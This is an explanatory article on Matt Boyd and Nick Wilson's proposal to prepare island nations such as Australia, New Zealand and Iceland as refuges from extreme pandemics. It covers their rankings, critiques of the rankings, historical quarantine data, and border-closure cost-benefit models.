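# Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's proposal for island refuges against extreme pandemics

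## What did Boyd and Wilson propose, and why whole island nations?

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson proposed using whole island nations as refuges from pandemics severe enough to threaten human survival. A refuge nation would prepare in advance to shut itself off from such a pandemic, and would later help rebuild civilization. Boyd is a philosopher and health researcher who directs a consultancy, Adapt Research. Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago in Wellington. They made the proposal in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published online on 23 September 2019 and in print in February 2020. A second paper in the same journal, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, published on 22 April 2021, added more factors and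 early data from COVID-19. In both papers, Australia ranked first, New Zealand second and Iceland third.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Häggström and Rhodes, *Guest editorial*, 2019). Extinction fits this definition, and so does a future in which scattered survivors never regain anything like modern science or medicine. Boyd and Wilson want to prevent both, and in 2021 they gave their aim as safeguarding "the survival of humanity and a flourishing technological civilization".

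In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2014) uses "refuge" to mean a place designed specifically to survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery. Island nations such as Iceland stretch that definition because they weren't designed for this purpose, but Boyd and Wilson propose preparing them for it.

### From an engineered pathogen to a rebuilt civilization

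Boyd and Wilson's argument starts from the risk that biotechnology could cause a pandemic worse than any nature has produced. Humanity survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern science, and Beckstead quotes the immunologist Peter Doherty's view that no pandemic is likely to wipe out the species. Wilson told Gerritsen (2020), for *How would New Zealand cope in a global catastrophe?*, that a repeat of the 1918 influenza concerns him, but that pandemics engineered by states or even terrorists concern him more. In the University of Otago's announcement of the first paper, Boyd said that people could "wittingly or unwittingly" release a modified organism able to kill everyone, and his worst case is the release of several at once.

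Infected people can walk or drive across land borders, and no government can watch every kilometre of a long one. An island has a limited number of ports and airports. If its government shuts them before the pathogen arrives, and its people can produce their own food and energy, the island may stay uninfected while the disease spreads across the continents. The survivors, in Wilson's words an "isolated, technologically-adept population", could then resettle the rest of the world and restart large-scale technological society.

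Every step has to work, and the timing of the closure is perhaps the least certain. A pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill could arrive before the order to close. Boyd and Wilson themselves said that the capacity to shut borders rapidly, once a threat had been detected elsewhere, remained relatively unexplored. The International Health Regulations, the global agreement on controlling the spread of disease, also do not generally support closing borders in a pandemic, though Boyd answers that they are based on scenarios well short of a threat to all humanity. In February 2020 New Zealand's director of public health, Carolyn McElnay, told Gerritsen that the country could in theory close its borders but that this was unlikely to halt a disease. In *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (2017), Boyd, Wilson and their co-authors had already found that closure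 would be worth its cost in a severe enough pandemic, provided that it had some chance of working.

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson distinguished surviving from thriving, and thriving locally from restarting a global industrial civilization. They also conceded that earlier work on refuges, including their own, may not have stressed trade enough. An island that keeps a pathogen out may still slide towards a pre-industrial economy if it cannot replace its refined fuel or machine parts.

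### The population floor and the rule on land borders

The 20 states in the first paper all had more than 250,000 people and no land border. The minimum population follows from the aim of rebuilding. According to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020), Wilson explained that smaller islands may well survive, but that rebuilding would need a diverse range of technical experts.

Boyd drew the contrast more sharply in *The Scholar of Doom*, an October 2021 interview in *North & South*. He said people on the Pitcairn Islands, a Pacific territory with around 50 inhabitants, might live through the catastrophe but could not do brain surgery or rocket engineering, which require a huge base of knowledge and extensive supporting infrastructure. Without a certain scale, he said, humanity would go back thousands of years. A brain surgeon needs anaesthetists, a scanner, technicians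 to repair it, reliable electricity, sterile supplies and a medical school to train a successor, and each of those needs further specialists.

On this reasoning some floor makes sense, but 250,000 looks low. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green (2019) judged that New Zealand, with 4.7 million people, might keep civilization going on its own at about a mid-twentieth-century level, without an advanced computer industry. If that is right, a nation of 300,000 would lose much more technology. Boyd and Wilson do see size above the floor as an advantage. According to the University of Otago's announcement, they think a larger population makes a refuge more likely to reboot global civilization.

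The bar on land borders rules out states such as Indonesia and the United Kingdom, each of which shares an island with a neighbour. Boyd and Wilson left open the question of whether planners should instead prefer large islands within a state, such as Tasmania, Hokkaido or New Zealand's South Island. Such an island can have an extra stretch of sea between it and the outbreak, but it has fewer people and industries to draw on than the whole nation.

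### The weight of future generations

Boyd calls his approach utilitarian. He told North & South that the goal is the greatest benefit for the greatest number of people, and he counts future generations among them. On this view, the harm of extinction is far greater than the deaths of everyone alive, because extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

This makes even a small change in the odds look valuable. Suppose a refuge costs C and lowers the probability of extinction by p. The cost per life saved is high if we count only the few people inside the shelter. If we also count N future people, the expected cost per life is roughly C/(pN), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Beckstead similarly argued that refuges have an unimpressive expected cost per life saved but could have an impressive cost per future generation allowed to exist.

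The result depends on how much future people matter, and Boyd and Wilson did not assume that everyone shared their view. In *New Zealand needs a method to agree on a value framework* (2018), they called for public engagement to determine how society values future lives, and wrote that a just allocation of resources must also account for solidarity with the present. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Boyd expressed some sympathy for a justification that does not rely on adding up welfare. It comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who values the continuation of undertakings that span generations and to which each person contributes a small part.

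The case for an island refuge depends less on concern for future people than the case for a bunker does. A successful border closure would also protect the millions who already live on the island, so voters have an ordinary reason to support it. The argument is harsher toward the people shut out, and Boyd accepts that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to let a person die will object.

### Bunkers, outposts and nations

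Most earlier proposals were for much smaller refuges. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances, and the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed self-sufficient underground refuges that would always be occupied. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, said a successful refuge should be isolated and self-sufficient, and took "surface-independence" as the gold standard. A refuge cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground or in space, would protect its occupants from both the catastrophe and dangerous survivors, but it would be hard to build. Baum and colleagues discussed synthesizing food chemically, removing waste heat through pipes, groundwater or ice, and sharing the expense of a space refuge with missions that had other purposes. An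 island nation falls well short of their standard for isolation, but it already has much of what it needs to be self-sufficient.

Turchin and Green systematically reviewed islands and described 15. Their ideal refuge lies several thousand kilometres from large settlements, has no airport and holds between 100 and 1,000 people. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a scientific station, some 3,000 sheep and no airstrip. It also has no large trees, so survivors could be permanently stranded without materials to build ships. They concluded that, in general, smaller islands could shelter people from more severe catastrophes, but with a longer recovery and a higher chance of failure.

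Turchin and Green also wrote about large islands, not only outposts. They argued that after a social collapse, people on the continents might live by scavenging and looting the remains of the old economy and lose the skills to replace it. A large island with universities, natural resources and adequate defences, such as New Zealand or Iceland, could keep its schools open and become a centre of reconstruction. Boyd and Wilson's proposal is close to this part of the survey, but they also compared nations on common measures and called for the best-placed ones to prepare.

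The most developed scepticism about refuges came from Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in an article published online in November 2014 and in print in 2015. He argued that a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when nobody outside could. Most proposed catastrophes don't meet all three conditions. Some, such as an alien invasion or a runaway AI, would kill the people in the refuge too. Others would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere. The world also already has accidental refuges, including Swiss civil defence bunkers, nuclear submarines and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. He allowed that engineered pandemics might be an exception. He doubted that people in a refuge would be the only survivors even then, but thought they might be the only ones able to rebuild an advanced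 civilization.

A populated island nation avoids many of the problems with purpose-built refuges. Beckstead objected that such a refuge would add almost nothing to the world's stock of people, food and skills. Australia has some 25 million people, as well as farms, hospitals and engineers. Its people would not have to reach a shelter in time, and their food would not run out after a year, as it would in most bunkers. Hanson expected that a hundred survivors would have to start again from hunting and gathering, but a working nation would not. Beckstead saw the most promise in isolation and coordination, and an island nation with closed borders and a functioning government has some of both.

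Other doubts apply at least as much to a nation as to a bunker. Someone set on killing everyone could spray a pathogen from aircraft or, as Beckstead suggested, engineer it to travel in animals. Turchin and Green point out that migratory birds often land on islands. A country with daily international flights is also more exposed at the start of a pandemic than a sealed shelter. Even if an educated society survived, its recovery wouldn't be guaranteed. The historian Joel Mokyr holds that technological civilization arose from an unusual set of cultural practices. Beckstead drew on Mokyr's work and noted that even survivors who knew those practices might never rebuild such a civilization.

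Australia, New Zealand and Iceland are accidental refuges that will exist whether or not anyone plans for a pandemic, so the proposal's benefit is only the extra chance of survival and recovery that preparation adds. Preparation may cost less than digging a bunker, but the extra chance is difficult to estimate. Choosing a nation over a bunker also doesn't address Beckstead's argument. He conjectured that conventional work on biosecurity, among other measures, would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe without recovery.

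### The quarantines of 1918

Island governments have tried to keep a pandemic out before, and some succeeded for a time. For *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, McLeod, Baker, Wilson and colleagues (2008) searched the medical literature and government archives and found information on border control for 11 of 25 jurisdictions. They called a quarantine strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone ashore. Four places met this definition: American Samoa, which required five days, and mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia, which required seven.

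| Jurisdiction | Border measure | Arrival of influenza | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, from 23 November 1918 | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, from 27 January 1919 | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, from October 1918 | Early January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, imposed by Australia on departing ships, from late 1918 | July 1921 | Under 10 |
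| New Zealand | No systematic control | About October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 1918 | 52 |
| Western Samoa | None | 1918 | 220 |

American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, recorded no influenza deaths, even when the virus reached it in 1920. Western Samoa, by contrast, lost between 19% and 22% of its population, the worst death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic. Food shortages and a lack of medical help added to the toll. Fiji and Tahiti tried a partial quarantine, in which officials routinely released passengers without symptoms, and it failed in both places.

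Quarantine cannot explain the whole pattern. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet a far smaller share of its population died than in Fiji. McLeod and colleagues could not say why places that the virus reached late suffered less, though it may have weakened over time, and the populations differed in prior immunity, poverty and crowding. They thought remoteness was unlikely to explain the delays, because so few places in the Pacific escaped. The only ones they found with no reported arrival by 1922 were the Lau and Yasawa Islands in Fiji.

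Influenza eventually reached all four of the strictly quarantined places, which is a problem for Boyd and Wilson's proposal. A delay of a few months helped in 1919 because the disease killed relatively few people when it arrived. Against a pathogen designed to kill everyone, a delay helps only if the islanders use it to develop a vaccine or treatment, or if the disease dies out elsewhere before it reaches them. Modern air traffic is also faster and more frequent than the shipping of 1918. McLeod and colleagues suggested that islands could still trade by ship or plane in a future pandemic if crews stayed on board and health officials monitored the workers who handled cargo. But they had influenza in mind, and a single lapse would do far more harm with the kind of organism that Boyd and Wilson fear.

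## How were the islands ranked, and does the ranking hold up?

In their 2019 paper, Boyd and Wilson ranked 20 sovereign island states to demonstrate a method, and they described their data as illustrative. They used published figures to describe each state in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society, and combined the results into a single score from 0 to 1, called a composite indicator. The news site ScienceAlert described this score as an average. It also reported two entry rules besides the minimum population and the ban on land borders: the United Nations had to recognise the state, and no bridge could connect it to another country.

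News reports of the paper don't list all nine domains or their weights, but they do mention several factors that helped or hurt a state's score: GDP, food production, energy production, remoteness, natural hazards, political stability and social capital (the trust and social ties that help people cooperate).

### The 2019 order and the 2021 revision

The website Global & Disaster Medicine published the full ranking of the 20 states. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) lists the ten states that Boyd and Wilson rated highest in the 2021 paper.

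| Rank in 2019 | State | Score in 2019 | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | New Zealand | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Iceland | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Malta | Below 0.50 | Top ten |
| 5 | Japan | Below 0.50 | Top ten |
| 6 | Cape Verde | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 7 | Bahamas | Below 0.50 | Top ten |
| 8 | Trinidad and Tobago | Below 0.50 | Top ten |
| 9 | Barbados | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
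| 10 | Madagascar | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 11 | Cuba | Below 0.50 | Top ten |
| 12 | Mauritius | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 13 | Fiji | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 14 | Maldives | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 15 | Sri Lanka | Below 0.50 | Top ten |
| 16 | Comoros | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 17 | Solomon Islands | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 18 | Jamaica | Below 0.50 | Top ten |
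| 19 | Philippines | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |
| 20 | Vanuatu | Below 0.50 | Outside top ten |

Boyd and Wilson found it "somewhat unsurprising" that rich, fairly remote nations with enough food or energy of their own did best. Australia came first because it produces far more of both than it needs, according to the University of Otago. New Zealand has similar advantages on a smaller scale. Boyd told North & South that the country grows much more food than its people can eat, that hydroelectricity could meet almost all of its energy needs if carefully managed, and that its people trust their government. By energy he presumably meant electricity, since New Zealand imports more liquid fuel than it exports.

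Iceland's main weakness in 2019 was food. Boyd and Wilson suggested that Iceland could grow more, waste less and feed people some of the root vegetables that farmers now grow for animals (quoted in Felton, 2019, *If Disease X Hits, Study Suggests This Is Where Humanity Should Go*). They thought these changes might make Iceland the best refuge.

Several lower-ranked states had no energy supplies of their own and lacked the social capital and political stability needed for cooperation after a catastrophe. Some could rise by producing more food and energy, but a government can do little about its country's exposure to natural hazards. Neither wealth nor a large population guaranteed a high score. Malta and Japan both scored below 0.50, and Sri Lanka, with about 21 million people, ranked just behind the much smaller Maldives.

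For the 2021 paper, Boyd and Wilson considered five additional factors and built the score from 14 global indices. The top three kept their order, but the gap between Australia and New Zealand widened from 0.03 to 0.07. Iceland's score fell from 0.64 to 0.58, but the two scores come from different sets of measures, so the drop doesn't mean Iceland had become a worse refuge.

The lower ranks changed more. Cuba, Sri Lanka and Jamaica entered the top ten, and Cape Verde, Barbados and Madagascar left it. Jamaica had been 18th out of 20. Since revising the measures can move a country that far, planners can learn very little from its exact position in either list.

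### What a change of weights can do

A composite score depends on how much each measure counts. With three measures, the score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where each x is a country's result on one measure, from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The two islands below are invented, and so are all their numbers.

| | Island A | Island B |
|---|---|---|
| Food and energy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Isolation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
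| Political stability | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score if all three count equally | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Score if isolation counts for half and the others for a quarter each | 0.625 | 0.725 |

Island A ranks first if the three measures count equally, but raising isolation's weight from a third to just over 37.5%, with the other two measures splitting the rest evenly, puts Island B ahead. The choice depends on whether someone worries mainly about keeping a pathogen out, which favors B, or about feeding people and keeping order afterwards, which favors A.

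The division between the top three countries and the rest looks much more secure than the order among the three. Suppose the nine domains in the 2019 paper counted equally and each ran from 0 to 1. A single domain could then add at most one ninth, or about 0.11, to a country's score. Australia led New Zealand by only 0.03, so a modest correction in one domain could have reversed their order. Iceland trailed Australia by 0.07, which a large improvement in one domain could make up, in line with what Boyd and Wilson wrote about its food supply. Every other state was more than 0.14 behind Iceland, too far for any single domain to close the gap, though changing the weights across all the domains could have a bigger effect.

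Averaging also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which suits a refuge poorly. A hypothetical third island with perfect scores for food and stability but only 0.1 for isolation would average 0.70, the same as Island A, yet the pathogen would very probably reach it. Boyd and Wilson's entry rules set minimum standards for population and land borders, but a country that meets them can still offset a serious food shortage with high scores elsewhere. A planner could avoid this by requiring a minimum score on every essential measure, or by multiplying the scores instead of adding them, but would still have to decide which measures matter.

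Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that the choice of weights needed more research, and so did the choice of measures.

### What a national score leaves out

Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that data on food, energy and wealth don't directly measure how quickly a government would close its borders. A country with excellent farms and dams could still fail as a refuge if its government acted a week too late. The 2021 paper added some evidence on this from the early months of COVID-19, when islands did relatively well.

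The researchers also said the effects of future climate change needed deeper study. When the ranking circulated on Caribbean social media in January 2020, Global Voices noted that the Bahamas was still recovering from Hurricane Dorian and that top-ranked Australia was fighting severe bushfires. It was also unclear how the people of a chosen country would feel about its selection.

A national score can also hide large differences within a country. Australia's 0.71 covers both Tasmania, an island with about half a million people, and Sydney, a major international gateway. Boyd suggested in his North & South interview that Tasmania and New Zealand's South Island could work together in a catastrophe, with flights between Hobart and Christchurch. Together they would have more people and a more varied economy than either has alone. The ranking can't include such a pairing because it only scores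 sovereign states.

Boyd has also faced what he calls the "white-saviour criticism", because the populations of the top three are largely European. He says he understands it, but replies that these countries happen to be the best suited at present for preserving technology, and that Jamaica or Fiji could become refuges with the right measures. His reply is reasonable given the aim of rebuilding an industrial society, for which existing wealth and institutions matter, but it also means that the ranking partly reflects which countries are already rich. Working out where a given sum would add the most protection would require a different calculation, and might produce a different list.

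### King and Jones's ranking

In July 2021, three months after Boyd and Wilson's second paper, Nick King and Aled Jones of Anglia Ruskin University in Britain published *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'*. They ranked New Zealand first and Australia fourth among countries that might keep some of today's social and technical organisation through a worldwide collapse. They considered a collapse caused by some combination of climate change, resource depletion, ecological destruction and pandemics, which might take less than a year or several decades. They expected organised societies to persist in some places because of "favourable starting conditions", largely outside anyone's control, and did not propose refuges for governments to prepare.

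King and Jones began with the top 20 countries in the University of Notre Dame's Global Adaptation Index, which combines 45 indicators of how vulnerable a country is to climate change and how ready it is to adapt. They then rated each country on a five-step scale for three further measures. According to Statista, these were self-sufficiency, isolation and carrying capacity (the land's ability to support its population). Five countries scored more than 10 out of 15. For the final ranking, they combined these ratings with the climate index, which Statista says made up half of the result.

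| Country | Final place | Place in the climate index | Farmland per person (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Iceland | 2 | 9 | 5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 11 | 0.3 |
| Australia | 4 | 13 | 15.8 |
| Ireland | 5 | 20 | 0.9 |

The five countries finished in the same order as in the climate index. Australia came fourth despite having by far the most farmland per person, so its lower place seems to reflect the weight King and Jones gave to climate change more than any disagreement with Boyd and Wilson about food or isolation. In discussing each country in detail, King and Jones focused on Tasmania as the favourable part of Australia. They also became less confident about the United Kingdom, which Boyd and Wilson had excluded, along with Ireland, under their rule on land borders.

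All three of Boyd and Wilson's leading candidates are on this shortlist, but this is weaker support than it appears because both teams rewarded isolation and self-sufficiency, so they were likely to favour similar places. Jones, quoted in The Spinoff's *NZ tops list of societies likeliest to survive global collapse of civilisation* (2021), acknowledged as much. He said that once he had decided a country must be temperate and able to protect its borders, it was "quite obvious" with hindsight that large islands with complex societies would make the list. The study also offers no check on the lower part of Boyd and Wilson's order, because only four of their 20 states (Australia, New Zealand, Iceland and Japan) were in the climate index's top 20.

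King and Jones called their own analysis "simple and superficial", arguing that more detail would give a false impression of precision about something so unpredictable. They also made the generous assumptions that domestic manufacturing could keep electricity grids running to some degree and that farmers could manage without imported fertiliser and machinery. They disregarded large-scale use of liquid fuel because they expected mass transport to shrink anyway. New Zealand's first place depends on these assumptions, because it has little heavy industry and would struggle to replace imported machine parts.

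### The 2026 review

In August 2026, *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) offered a much broader comparison. It reviewed research on which places are most resilient to global catastrophic risk, the risk of an enormous loss of life or wellbeing worldwide. Boyd was one of its eight authors. The review covered pandemics and other biological catastrophes. It also covered abrupt sunlight reduction, in which smoke, dust or volcanic gases block the sun and crops fail, and the loss of electricity and other infrastructure across whole continents, which a cyberattack or solar storm could cause.

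The reviewers found 3,200 records in a database search and kept 75 after several rounds of screening. Specialists in subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear winter and cyberattacks added another 77 documents from their own knowledge, for a total of 152. The reviewers noted every factor that even one document linked to resilience. They also recorded each country that a document named as resilient or vulnerable, added countries they thought fit the factors, and counted the mentions.

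Australia came up most often and was the only country that documents directly named as resilient in all three groups of catastrophe. New Zealand and Japan also qualify if the reviewers' own inferences are counted. Australia has a varied climate, large food exports and a good industrial base. But it relies on imported fuel and medicine, its alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target, and it is among the rich countries most vulnerable to climate change. Jehn and colleagues concluded that no place on Earth is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe.

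Iceland fared worse in the review than in Boyd and Wilson's ranking. The review described its economy as very small and heavily dependent on trade, and its northern position would expose it to severe cooling if the sun dimmed. For pandemics alone, Jehn and colleagues found that Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries met almost every criterion except remoteness. They singled out Norway for its oil and hydropower. Boyd and Wilson considered only islands, so they could not have reached that result.

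The order also changes with the type of catastrophe. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) lists the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the five most resilient island nations, alongside the pair's usual top three. In the 2019 pandemic ranking, those two countries had come 17th and last. Both grow a large food surplus, which matters a great deal when harvests fail elsewhere, but they lack the industry to sustain a technological society without trade.

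Jehn and colleagues argued that trade-offs between hazards make it difficult to rank countries with a single composite score. Isolation helps a country keep out a disease, but leaves it far from help if its power grid fails. A large industrial base can produce emergency food when sunlight is reduced, but it usually relies on digital systems that a cyberattack would disable. They wrote that the available evidence couldn't settle questions such as "Is low inequality more important than domestic fertilizer production?", and that many of these questions concern values. They suggested that an index could instead have separate scores for each hazard, and possibly for prevention, immediate response and recovery, which users could combine using their own weights.

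This criticism applies only partly to Boyd and Wilson, who ranked islands mainly for one hazard. The review found less tension among the factors that help in a pandemic than among those for other catastrophes. But a pandemic refuge has to keep the disease out and later help to rebuild the world. Remoteness helps with the first, while a large population and a broad industrial base help with the second. A single score still has to trade these factors against each other, and separate scores for survival and recovery would show where a country is weak.

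The review also does not independently confirm that Australia and New Zealand belong at the top. It draws on several of Boyd and Wilson's own studies, and counting mentions favors countries that researchers have already chosen to study. Jehn and colleagues acknowledged that many of the relevant papers came from a small group who focus on Australia and New Zealand, and that other countries might be just as resilient but have not been studied.

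## What would a refuge island have to prepare, and who would be let in?

Boyd and Wilson stressed in 2022 that even the highest-ranked islands might not yet be able to survive on their own. Their ideas for changing this mostly concern New Zealand and come from research papers, a policy briefing and Boyd's interviews.

### Closing the border within hours

Decision-makers may have only hours to act, according to *What plans and emergency laws might be required*, a conference abstract on how islands could close their borders. Wilson, Boyd and colleagues therefore argued in a 2017 policy briefing, *Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?*, that the law should let the prime minister stop air travel within hours, even while the facts were highly uncertain. They also wanted the major parties to endorse the plan beforehand, so that political posturing would not delay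 it, and officials to simulate every key step. The University of Otago repeated the call for rehearsals when it announced the first island paper in 2019.

The conference abstract proposed protecting political leaders from lawsuits by tourism companies and by citizens stranded abroad. It also proposed compensating vulnerable industries or requiring them to buy insurance. Boyd listed legal protection and compensation again in his interview with North & South. Compensation could speed up the decision to close the border, because leaders may hesitate to bankrupt an industry over a threat that might not materialise. Insurance looks less dependable, since insurers would face claims from a whole industry at once during a global crisis.

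Closing the border almost completely may still achieve little. *Small islands and pandemic influenza* (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues, 2009) modelled 17 Pacific countries and territories that cut arrivals by 99% but did not quarantine the remaining travellers. Only six would probably escape a pandemic in which each case infected 1.5 others on average. To keep the chance of an outbreak below 50%, an island could admit no more than 380 travellers over the whole pandemic, or 115 if each case infected three others. Nearly three quarters of infected visitors would have no symptoms on arrival, so screening for symptoms would raise Tonga's chance of escape only from 32% to 46%. By comparison, New Zealand had about 151,000 foreign visitors in the country on an average day in the mid-2010s.

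### The costs and benefits of closure

In their 2017 study *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, Boyd, Wilson and three co-authors built a spreadsheet model of New Zealand. In Scenario A, 40% of the population caught the disease and 12,400 people died, a death rate half that of New Zealanders of European descent in the 1918 pandemic. In Scenario B, 50% caught it and 124,000 people died, or 2.75% of the population.

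The researchers valued a year of healthy life at NZ$45,000, roughly New Zealand's GDP per person, and discounted future years by 3% annually. On this basis, saving a child under five was worth NZ$1.29 million, and saving someone aged 65 to 69 was worth NZ$521,000. They added the costs of medical care and illness that closure would avoid, then subtracted the tourism revenue it would lose. The main analysis assumed that closure kept the disease out completely and that trade in goods continued. Other versions relaxed each assumption.

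| Scenario | Net benefit of 12 weeks' closure (NZ$ billion) | Net benefit of 26 weeks' closure (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A, closure works and trade continues | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| A, closure fails but cases and deaths fall by 10% | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| A, closure works but all trade stops | −23.2 | −52.5 |
| A with five times the deaths, closure works but all trade stops | 23.9 | −5.3 |
| B, closure works and trade continues | 119.0 | 117.2 |
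| B, closure fails but cases and deaths fall by 10% | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| B, closure works but all trade stops | 82.9 | 53.7 |

If closure worked and trade continued, closing for 50 weeks was worthwhile once expected deaths reached 0.15% of the population, or nearly 7,000 people at the time. Most of the benefit came from the value placed on lives. When only the direct costs to the health system were counted, a 12-week closure gained NZ$0.3 billion and a 26-week closure lost NZ$0.6 billion.

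The researchers did not estimate how likely closure was to work, but their figures show how likely it would need to be. In Scenario A, with 26 weeks of closure and a slow return of tourists, success gains NZ$9.3 billion and failure loses NZ$3.7 billion. If q is the chance of success, closure pays on average when

9.3q − 3.7(1 − q) > 0,

which means that q must exceed about 28%. In Scenario B, closure pays even when it fails, but only because the researchers assumed that a delay would still prevent a tenth of the cases and deaths.

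Time matters more if trade stops, as in Scenario B, where each extra week costs about NZ$2.1 billion and the benefit would run out after roughly a year. This probably overstates the financial loss, because the model counts every missed export as permanently lost. The researchers noted that farmers could keep cattle on pasture, foresters could leave trees growing, and exporters could stockpile milk powder. But the price of an import can understate its importance, since a country that runs out of diesel loses much more than the diesel would have cost.

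### When to close, and what international rules allow

In *Border closure for island nations?* (2020), Boyd, Baker and Wilson asked which diseases might justify closing the border, considering how easily each one spreads, how many patients it kills and how well existing measures could contain it. Only four possibilities seemed serious enough: a new influenza at least as bad as that of 1918, smallpox, an unknown natural disease that spreads through the air, and a synthetic pathogen, such as plague bacteria altered to resist antibiotics. They also cited a later economic analysis, in which a successful six-month closure was worth NZ$7.9 billion in Scenario A and NZ$144 billion in a pandemic with ten times as many deaths.

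The International Health Regulations are meant to avoid "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". A country that refuses entry to travellers for more than 24 hours must give the World Health Organization (WHO) its public health reasons and scientific evidence. Boyd and colleagues concluded from this that the rules seem to permit closure if the reasons are compelling. But a government that acts within hours will have little evidence to offer. Wilson and colleagues had suggested that New Zealand work with the WHO on guidance specifically for islands, which could specify in advance what evidence would be enough.

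Boyd and Wilson were finishing their 2020 article as COVID-19 began to spread. They put its fatality risk at about 1% and wrote that full closure probably wasn't justified, though restrictions on travel from affected countries might be. Yet if 40% of New Zealanders had caught the virus, as in Scenario A, and 1% of them had died, the deaths would have equaled 0.4% of the population. That is well above the 2017 threshold, although the threshold assumes that closure works and trade continues. By the time the article appeared on 7 April 2020, nearly every government had imposed some form of border closure. Even advocates of island refuges hesitated to recommend full closure early in the outbreak, so officials need the measurable triggers that the article asked them to define.

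### Trade without contact

These plans close the border to people more than to goods. Cargo crews would stay aboard or live in guarded quarters at the port, and police, customs officers and the military would keep them apart from residents. The 2017 study included a stricter version in which cargo could pass through only one port and one airport, and the workers there would also live apart from other residents. The researchers assumed that this would halve trade.

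The 2020 review *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* was more pessimistic, concluding that complete closure is probably unfeasible even for isolated islands because they need imported food and medical supplies. Isolating crews partly answers that objection. The island would then be what Baum and Adams call an open refuge, one that keeps some contact with the outside world, rather than a closed one. But isolating crews would not help if the pandemic left other countries unable to produce and ship goods.

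### Plenty of food but little fuel

Boyd and Wilson examined that kind of isolation in their 2022 study of abrupt sunlight reduction. They combined estimates of each island nation's food production with models of how crops would respond to a nuclear winter, then looked in detail at New Zealand. In the preprint, whose figures changed slightly before publication, the country's food production fell from 9,569 to 4,000 kilocalories per person per day in the most severe scenario, still well above the 2,200 they considered sufficient. A pandemic wouldn't reduce sunlight, so food should be even more plentiful. New Zealand's major food exports normally contain almost four times as many calories as its people eat.

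Producing, processing and delivering that food takes fuel and machinery. Wilson and Ragnarsson (2026) report in *Resiliency Examples to Global Catastrophic Risk among Island Jurisdictions* that New Zealand imports all of its diesel, as well as seeds, fertiliser, agricultural chemicals and farm machinery. The 2022 study put the country's energy self-sufficiency at 76%, compared with 320% for Australia. New Zealand's share of world manufactured exports was less than a fifth of Australia's.

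The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive such a catastrophe with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagreed, arguing that as fuel ran low and irreplaceable components failed, one breakdown could cause others until the country was left with something like an eighteenth-century agricultural economy.

The 2022 study listed possible remedies, which Boyd and Wilson said were not yet recommendations or in any order of priority:

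- Farms could switch to machinery that runs on biodiesel, hydrogen or electricity.
- The country could restore its ability to refine oil until it no longer needed imports.
- Officials could plan fuel rationing and rehearse a complete loss of fuel and component imports.
- Engineers could identify the parts of the power, water and communications systems that nobody in New Zealand can replace, and stockpile the critical ones.

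In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025), Boyd and Wilson added minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport, and biofuel made from canola, animal fat or wood. They called the loss of trade New Zealand's greatest vulnerability. At least one plant already makes oil from local canola, and Wilson and Ragnarsson thought it could perhaps be converted to biodiesel. These measures would do as much for the proposal as a faster border closure, because the island has to keep farming and transport running as well as stay uninfected.

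### Defence and agreements between states

A country that became known as the safest place on Earth might attract desperate people, or a hostile navy. In the 2017 study, the military was expected to detect yachts and private jets and send them to other countries or to uninhabited offshore islands. Boyd said in the North & South interview that New Zealand's weak armed forces were a problem for a refuge. The 2022 study suggested drones, surveillance, fighter jets or alliances with Australia, Indonesia or the Philippines.

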